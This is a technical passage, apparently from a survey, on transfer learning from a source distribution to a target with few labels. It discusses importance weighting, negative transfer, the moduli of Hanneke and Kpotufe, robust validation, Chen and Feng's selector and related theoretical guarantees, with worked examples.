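With thousands of weights and few target labels, a learner can choose weights that make the source data reproduce chance patterns in the target sample. Suppose 80% of messages containing the word "free" are spam in both source and target, and the learner has one such target message and 50 such source messages, 40 of them spam. Pooling almost always predicts spam for these messages and is wrong 20% of the time. If the learner instead chooses weights freely to fit the one target message, it keeps only the source messages with the same label. That target message is legitimate 20% of the time, and the learner then predicts "legitimate" for every message containing "free". Averaged over the two possible labels of the target message, its error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, the same as if it had no source data.

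Driss and colleagues saw overfitting with far more labels. When they used 3,000 target comparisons on specialised topics to weight the full source, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones fitted the target sample and made test performance worse. Discarding too much data also hurt performance. In the science and coding task, keeping only the top-scoring 10% of the source raised the test loss above 1 for all three selection methods, which is worse than random guessing.

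A bound for fixed weights does not apply here, because the learner chooses the weights after seeing the labels. A standard union bound over all weight vectors doesn't help either, since the number of vectors to cover grows exponentially with n + m. Awasthi and colleagues instead prove a bound that holds for all weights within a distance of 1 from p⁰ and becomes looser as ‖q − p⁰‖₁ grows. This is why BEST pulls the weights towards target-only weights.

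For weights that sum to one, with no target example above 1/n, the condition limits u to less than ½. Even at u = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the extra terms add about 0.85 to a bound on a loss that can't exceed 1. The learner can replace p⁰ with other reference weights fixed in advance, and the bound then penalizes only departures from those weights. The theory gives the algorithm a useful form for the penalty, but the learner has to set the penalty's strength by validating on target labels.

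The linear model may explain why a small target sample is sometimes enough to choose a very large number of weights. As the number of weak features grows, only the two strong coefficients affect the predictions. Each subset then corresponds to a point in a plane, and a few noise-free target labels are enough to compare those points. The target sample needed depends on how many different classifiers the weights can produce, which may be far fewer than the number of weight vectors.

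A learner can also restrict the weights directly. Driss and colleagues computed each weight from a fixed numerical representation of the example, using a formula with 4,609 adjustable numbers. On a source of about 45,000 comparisons, this gave similar test losses to learning a separate weight for each one. The formula also improved larger models and worked on source examples not used to fit it. They used another 100 target examples, separate from those that guided the weights, to decide when to stop training. A learner with only 100 target labels would have to divide them between guiding the weights and deciding when to stop.

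## Can a learner avoid doing worse than with target data alone?

A learner can always avoid negative transfer by ignoring the source. It is harder to keep that protection while still benefiting from a good source, without knowing beforehand whether the source is good. No method can guarantee a benefit from every source. Chen and Feng prove this for a broad class of targets whose label probabilities vary smoothly. If the source can be any distribution, the lowest worst-case excess risk falls with n at the same rate as it would without a source, however large m is. The proof pairs one fixed source with many possible targets, so the source sample gives no information about which target the learner faces. The learner can still hope for an excess risk never much higher than with target data alone, and lower when the source helps.

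### What accuracy on the source is worth

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026), in *Help Me Help You*, measure the value of a source with two functions. Both use excess risk relative to the best classifier in H. The weak modulus, W(ε), is the largest target excess risk of any classifier in H whose source excess risk is at most ε. (The conversion curve answers a similar question about accuracy on the mixture.)

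In the earlier threshold example, where a threshold of ½ is best for both distributions, moving it away from ½ raises the target risk twice as fast as the source risk, so W(ε) = 2ε for small ε. A bound based on the discrepancy gives ε + ¼, which stays above ¼ however well the learner does on the source.

Let ε_S be the source excess risk that m source examples can guarantee, and ε_T the target excess risk that n target examples can guarantee. For a class of VC dimension d, these are of order √(d/m) and √(d/n), or smaller if the labels have little noise. Training on the source alone then guarantees a target excess risk of at most W(ε_S). A learner who knew which sample was more useful could guarantee

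min{ε_T, W(ε_S)}.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove, under mild conditions, that this is the best possible rate for a learner who knows only an upper bound on W. Most published measures of the distance between source and target provide only such a bound.

The strong modulus, W(ε_T, ε_S), also accounts for the classifiers that the target labels can rule out. Among the classifiers whose target excess risk is at most ε_T, some have a source risk within ε_S of the lowest in that group. The strong modulus is the largest target excess risk among these. It is never larger than the minimum above.

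Suppose the task is to tell ducks from hens in photographs. In the source, every duck is on water and every hen is on grass. In the target, half the ducks are on grass and half the hens are on water. H contains one rule that uses only the background and many rules that compare the width of the bill with a threshold. The best threshold makes no errors, and the bills look the same in both distributions, so each bill rule has the same risk on both. The background rule has a source risk of 0 and a target risk of 0.5. If ε_S = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.2, the guarantees are as follows.

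| Data | Guarantee | Largest target excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | W(ε_S) | 0.5 |
| Target only | ε_T | 0.2 |
| Both | W(ε_T, ε_S) | 0.01 |

The learner needs the target labels only to rule out the background rule, which is easy because that rule has about a one in a thousand chance of classifying all of ten target photographs correctly. The learner can then use the source labels to locate the bill threshold precisely. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a similar example with circles and squares, and prove that, in general, no learner can improve on the rate given by the strong modulus.

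### When two samples beat the better one

Combining the samples doesn't always improve on the better one in this way. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the strong modulus equals min{ε_T, W(ε_S)} whenever the loss is convex and continuous in the prediction and H is a convex set, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear regression with squared error is the standard example.

A regression version of the bird example shows why. The outcome is y = x₁ plus noise. In the target, x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, while in the source they are always equal. If the learner must predict with a multiple of one feature, a few target labels rule out x₂ and the source determines the multiplier. Now let it use any combination ax₁ + bx₂. The excess risks are

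source: (a + b − 1)²

target: (a − 1)² + b².

Even unlimited source data determine only that a + b = 1. The target excess risk is then 2b², and only target labels can reduce it. For example, if those labels guarantee a target excess risk of at most 0.02, b can still be as large as 0.1, since 2(0.1)² = 0.02.

The general proof uses the same kind of blend, combining a predictor that does well on the source but badly on the target with one that does well on both. Because the loss is convex, every weighted average of the two also does well on the source. As the weights change, the target excess risk moves continuously from one predictor's value to the other's, so some average has a target excess risk of exactly ε_T. Neither the source data nor the target labels can rule out that average.

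This result concerns rates and holds only up to constant factors. In the regression example, the source still reduces the number of unknown coefficients from two to one. In the mean-estimation example, which also uses squared error, the best weight gives an error of 1/(n + K), where K is the number of target observations that would be as informative as the source. This error is at least half the smaller of 1/n and 1/K, so combining the samples can at most halve the error of the better one.

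For other losses and classes, Hanneke and Kpotufe give an exact condition. Consider the classifiers that are best on the source, and call the worst target excess risk among them the pivot. Combining the samples brings no gain in rate if two things are true:

- Above the pivot, a classifier with lower target excess risk never has to have higher source excess risk.
- Below the pivot, whatever limit the target labels place on target excess risk, the source favours classifiers right at that limit.

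Both conditions hold for noiseless thresholds on a line if the right threshold is 0 in the target and 1 in the source. The target labels narrow the choice to thresholds near 0, and of these, the one closest to 1 fits the source data best but is the worst on the target. In the bird example, the pivot is 0.5 and the second condition fails, because once the background rule is eliminated, the best bill rule also fits the source data best.

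### Where pooling, fine-tuning and validation fall short

Hanneke and Kpotufe test common methods on very small examples, most of which have one input and two classifiers, "always +" and "always −". In the first, every target label is + and every source label is −. Once the number of source labels, m, exceeds the number of target labels, n, naive pooling picks "always −" and gets every target case wrong, whereas a single target label alone would have been enough to classify them all correctly.

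They also note that pooling can hurt even when the same classifier is best for both distributions, if the source is much noisier. Suppose + has a probability of 0.9 in the target and 0.501 in the source, with n = 25 target labels and m = 10,000 source labels. Each sample is expected to contain 20 more +'s than −'s, but in the source sample this difference has a standard deviation of 100. Pooling therefore picks "always −" about a third of the time, while training on the 25 target labels alone would almost never do so.

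In their version, fine-tuning first finds the classifiers that do well on the source, then picks the one among them with the lowest target training loss. This resembles training a network on the source, freezing its lower layers and adjusting only the top ones on the target. It works in the bird example because the first step keeps the good bill rules. In the example with opposite labels, however, the first step keeps only "always −", so no amount of target data can recover the right classifier. A network that keeps training all its layers on the target isn't limited to classifiers that do well on the source, so the counterexample doesn't directly apply to it.

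Validation fails in a different way, by sometimes rejecting the better source classifier. The learner trains one classifier on the source and one on the target, then keeps the one with fewer errors on a separate target sample. Suppose the label is + with probability 0.52 in both distributions, and the learner has unlimited source data and 101 target labels each for training and validation. Source training picks "always +", which is the better classifier. Target training picks "always −" in 34% of samples, and the validation labels also have a majority of − in 34% of samples, so the learner keeps the worse classifier about 12% of the time. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that for every n there is a probability of + for which validation has an excess risk of order 1/√n, even with unlimited data from a perfect source.

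In this example, validation fails to make full use of a good source, but it doesn't cause negative transfer. Training on all 202 target labels would pick the wrong classifier about 28% of the time.

The learner can fix this problem by keeping the source classifier unless its validation error exceeds the target classifier's by more than a tolerance of about ε_T. With a tolerance of 0.2, the learner would wrongly reject "always +" less than 1% of the time, but it would also usually accept a source classifier whose target risk is 0.1 higher than the target classifier's. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that this robust validation achieves the rate min{ε_T, W(ε_S)} whatever the relation between source and target. Such guarantees rule out an excess risk of a larger order than ε_T, but the chosen classifier can still be somewhat worse than the one trained on target data alone.

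Robust validation also can't reach the rate given by the strong modulus. In the bird example, source training may return the background rule, which makes no errors on the source data, and target training may return an imprecise bill rule. Validation then rejects the background rule and returns the imprecise bill rule. It can't select the precise bill rule because neither training run produced it.

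### Looking for a classifier that fits both samples

Hanneke and Kpotufe's own procedure keeps a whole set of candidates from each sample:

1. From the target sample, keep every classifier whose training loss is within a tolerance of the lowest. The learner sets the tolerance so that, with high probability, the set excludes every classifier with a target excess risk above ε_T and includes all those below a fixed fraction of ε_T.
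2. Form a set from the source sample in the same way, using ε_S.
3. If the two sets overlap, return any classifier that is in both.
4. If they don't, tighten the tolerance for the target set and return the classifier in the smaller set that has the lowest source loss.

The learner uses two confidence sets of classifiers, one for the source and one for the target. A classifier in both sets has low excess risk on both distributions, so the strong modulus bounds its target excess risk. If the sets don't overlap, the learner returns a classifier that fits the target sample well. With suitable tolerances, the guarantee is never worse than min{ε_T, W(ε_S)}, and the learner doesn't need either modulus as input.

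This procedure handles all the examples above. With opposite labels, the target set contains only "always +" and the source set only "always −", so the learner moves to step 4 and returns "always +". In the validation example, the target set usually contains both classifiers and the source set contains only the right one. In the bird example, the target set excludes the background rule and the source set excludes the imprecise bill rules.

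This procedure can be hard to carry out. In linear regression, each set is convex under the usual conditions, so standard optimisation methods can find a point in both. But combining the samples can't improve the rate in linear regression. With 0–1 loss, the sets generally have no simple shape, and even finding the classifier with the fewest training errors can be intractable. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as mostly theoretical and leave efficient versions for other losses to future work.

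The tolerance is another obstacle for rich classes. For the spam filter with 1,600 features and 100 target messages, √(d/n) is 4. A target set based on that figure would contain every classifier, so the learner would accept whatever fits the source. The procedure would give no protection unless the learner had a much sharper way to build the set.

### Checking a source-assisted classifier

Chen and Feng obtain a more specific guarantee by assuming more about the target. In their flat-boundary model, where the source has strength s in the target's direction and a tilt of up to τ, the best possible rate for positive s is

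1 / (n + s²/(1/m + τ²)).

An example shows why the source's contribution levels off at s²/τ². Suppose the source boundary runs east–west, with its + side facing north. The target's + side could face 16.7° east of north or 16.7° west of north. Both fit s = 1 and τ = 0.3, since the tangent of 16.7° is 0.3. The source distribution is the same in both cases, so a learner needs target labels to tell them apart.

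A learner who knew s and τ could calculate a suitable weight. Chen and Feng's selector does without this knowledge by splitting the samples into parts with different jobs:

1. One part of each sample gives an estimate of s. If the estimate isn't clearly positive, the learner uses target data only.
2. Otherwise, it sets the ratio of source weight to target weight, u/α, to the estimate of s times the ratio of source to target examples. It then trains a support vector machine on another part of both samples.
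3. A third part of the target sample gives a rough estimate of the target boundary, with a band of uncertainty around it. Outside the band, the source-assisted classifier must agree with the estimate. Inside it, the classifier is free to differ.
4. If the classifier fails this check, the learner returns a support vector machine trained on a fourth part of the target sample alone.

The weight in step 2 ignores the tilt, so it can be too high, and the check is meant to catch the cases where this matters. Errors are still possible inside the band, but they add little excess risk. The band's width is of order √(log(n + m)/n). The share of inputs inside it is proportional to the width, and so is the excess risk from each error there, because labels near the boundary are almost evenly split. The total excess risk is therefore of order log(n + m)/n. As with the confidence sets, the source data can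 determine only what the target labels leave unsettled.

Chen and Feng prove that, under this target model, the selector's excess risk is within a factor of order log(n + m) of the target-only rate for every source. If the source also fits the model, the excess risk is within the same factor of the best possible rate. When the source is good, the learner rarely needs the target-only classifier, so having it as a fallback adds little to the average risk.

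For small samples such as n = 50 and m = 1,000, the logarithmic factor is about 8 before any constants, so the guarantee allows a risk well above that of target-only training. The check is also impractical as written because it tests the classifier on a grid of points spaced about 1/(n + m)³ apart. For these sample sizes, that means more than 10¹⁸ points even in two dimensions. Chen and Feng don't have an efficient version.

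### When the source labels are reversed

The selector, like every weighting method, uses the source labels as they are. Chen and Feng construct a case where this is a disadvantage. One label is more common everywhere in the target, with an average probability between 75% and 81%. The other label has a probability between 95% and 97.5% everywhere in the source. The learner knows that the more common label differs between source and target, but not which label is more common in the target.

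A learner can predict the opposite of the source's majority label. With m = 20, the expected excess risk of this rule is at most 0.00000004. A learner with one ordinary source weight can do no better than set that weight to zero, which discards this information. With a single target label, it can then predict the wrong label 25% of the time.

Their Theorem 4 gives the weighting learner far more freedom. It can choose a separate non-negative weight for each example, using all the labels and the fact that the source is reversed. It could even discard everything except the few source examples with the right label. But it must then train a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on the weighted examples, with their original labels. If all n + m examples have the same wrong label, the weights make no difference, because a machine trained on only one label predicts that label everywhere.

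For n = 5 and m = 20, because such a sample can occur, the worst-case excess risk is at least 0.00018, over 4,500 times the bound for flipping. The ratio grows exponentially with m as long as n is at most m/2. The theorem shows that no choice of weights can always replace correcting the labels. It doesn't show that such flexible weighting would do badly in practice, since both risks are tiny.

### Target validation in a simulation

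In their simulations, Chen and Feng replaced the selector's check with ordinary cross-validation on the target sample. They used the spiral design described earlier, with n = 50, and averaged results over 1,000 simulated datasets. The learner chose from 14 settings, including target-only training, naive pooling and giving each sample half the weight. It trained on four fifths of the target sample and the whole source sample, measured the hinge loss on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fold in five different five-fold splits. It used the source only if doing so lowered the average held-out loss by more than 0.01.

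Chen and Feng changed one property of the source at a time.

| Change to the source | Naive pooling | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| More examples from a source identical to the target, m from 10 to 1,600 | Close to the best available weight | Much better than target only, but behind pooling at the largest m |
| Weaker labels with the same boundary, m = 1,000 | Error rises as the labels weaken | Lowers the source weight and limits the rise |
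| Boundary rotated by up to 180°, m = 1,000 | Error rises well above target only | Lowers the source weight, then returns to target only |

In a separate comparison by hinge loss, giving the source and target samples half the weight each led to a higher target error than target-only training once the angle passed a point between 60 and 90 degrees. At 135 degrees, cross-validation chose target-only training in all 100 samples that Chen and Feng examined in detail.

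These good results are compatible with the counterexample to validation, where the two classifiers differ in target risk by only 0.04, less than the sampling error of the validation score. In the spiral simulation, a badly rotated source raises target error enough to detect with 50 labels. The weakness that Hanneke and Kpotufe identified still appears in the first row of the table, where the source is perfect but cross-validation doesn't make full use of it.

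The two rules also apply their tolerances in opposite directions. Robust validation keeps the source unless it looks clearly worse, so it benefits from good sources but accepts some bad ones. Chen and Feng's rule drops the source unless it looks better, so it protects more against bad sources but gives up some small gains. With 50 labels, a learner can't get both advantages. If it chooses among 14 classifiers using a separate validation set of 50 labels, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence only that the chosen classifier's target risk is within about 0.5 of the lowest. With 1,000 labels, the margin is 0.11.

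The simulation covers one kernel and one target in two dimensions, with the same inputs in source and target. Its results support using cross-validation to protect against large conflicts between source and target labels, but give little evidence about how often cross-validation would miss smaller ones.

### Choosing the hypothesis class as well

So far H has been fixed, but in practice the learner often has to choose it. For this case, Hanneke and colleagues consider a nested sequence of classes and use the source sample to construct a confidence set for each. The learner finds the smallest class whose confidence set shares a classifier with the sets of all larger classes, and picks such a shared classifier. It then uses a held-out target sample and a tolerance to compare this classifier with one chosen from target data alone. The resulting guarantee is never worse than that of ordinary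 model selection on the target sample, up to constants and logarithms, and it improves if the smallest class containing the source's best classifier transfers well.

A different hypothesis class might transfer much better, but the learner can't always find out which one. The proof uses two nested classes of VC dimension 1. Target excess risk is at most equal to source excess risk in one class, but can be as large as the square root of source excess risk in the other. Ignoring constants, 10,000 noiseless source examples give a target excess risk of about 0.0001 with the first class and about 0.01 with the second.

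The examples that would show which class is which are so rare that, with at most 17 target labels, there is at least a 7/8 chance that neither sample contains any. Every learner therefore does badly in at least one possible case, even if it can return a classifier from outside both classes. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether further assumptions about the classes would narrow the gap between such a learner and one that is told which class transfers better.

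### Deciding how many source examples to add

For linear models, the learner can estimate the benefit of source data directly. *When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) covers ridge regression and a related classifier with several possible sources. The transfer gain is the target-only prediction error minus the error after adding some source examples. For ridge regression, the gain has an exact formula with a variance term and a bias term that depends on how far the source coefficients are from the target's.

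The true coefficients are unknown, so the method uses estimates and corrects for their noise, which would otherwise make two identical sources look different. The learner then adds source examples in chunks. At each step it chooses a source and how many examples to take, and adds them only if the estimated gain passes a test. Cherkaoui and colleagues prove that this test gives a non-negative gain with high probability, and report that it avoided negative transfer on synthetic and real data. The guarantee relies on the linear model, including the noise level in each sample.

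Adding a limited number of source examples at full weight lowers the error less than giving all of them a small weight. In the mean-estimation example, the expected error is lowest after adding 6 source observations, and adding more than 14 makes it higher than with the target data alone. The 6 observations lower the error by 5.5%, compared with 18% for all 1,000 at the best weight. However, a learner that adds examples at full weight can stop early, without collecting or storing source data that it would barely use.
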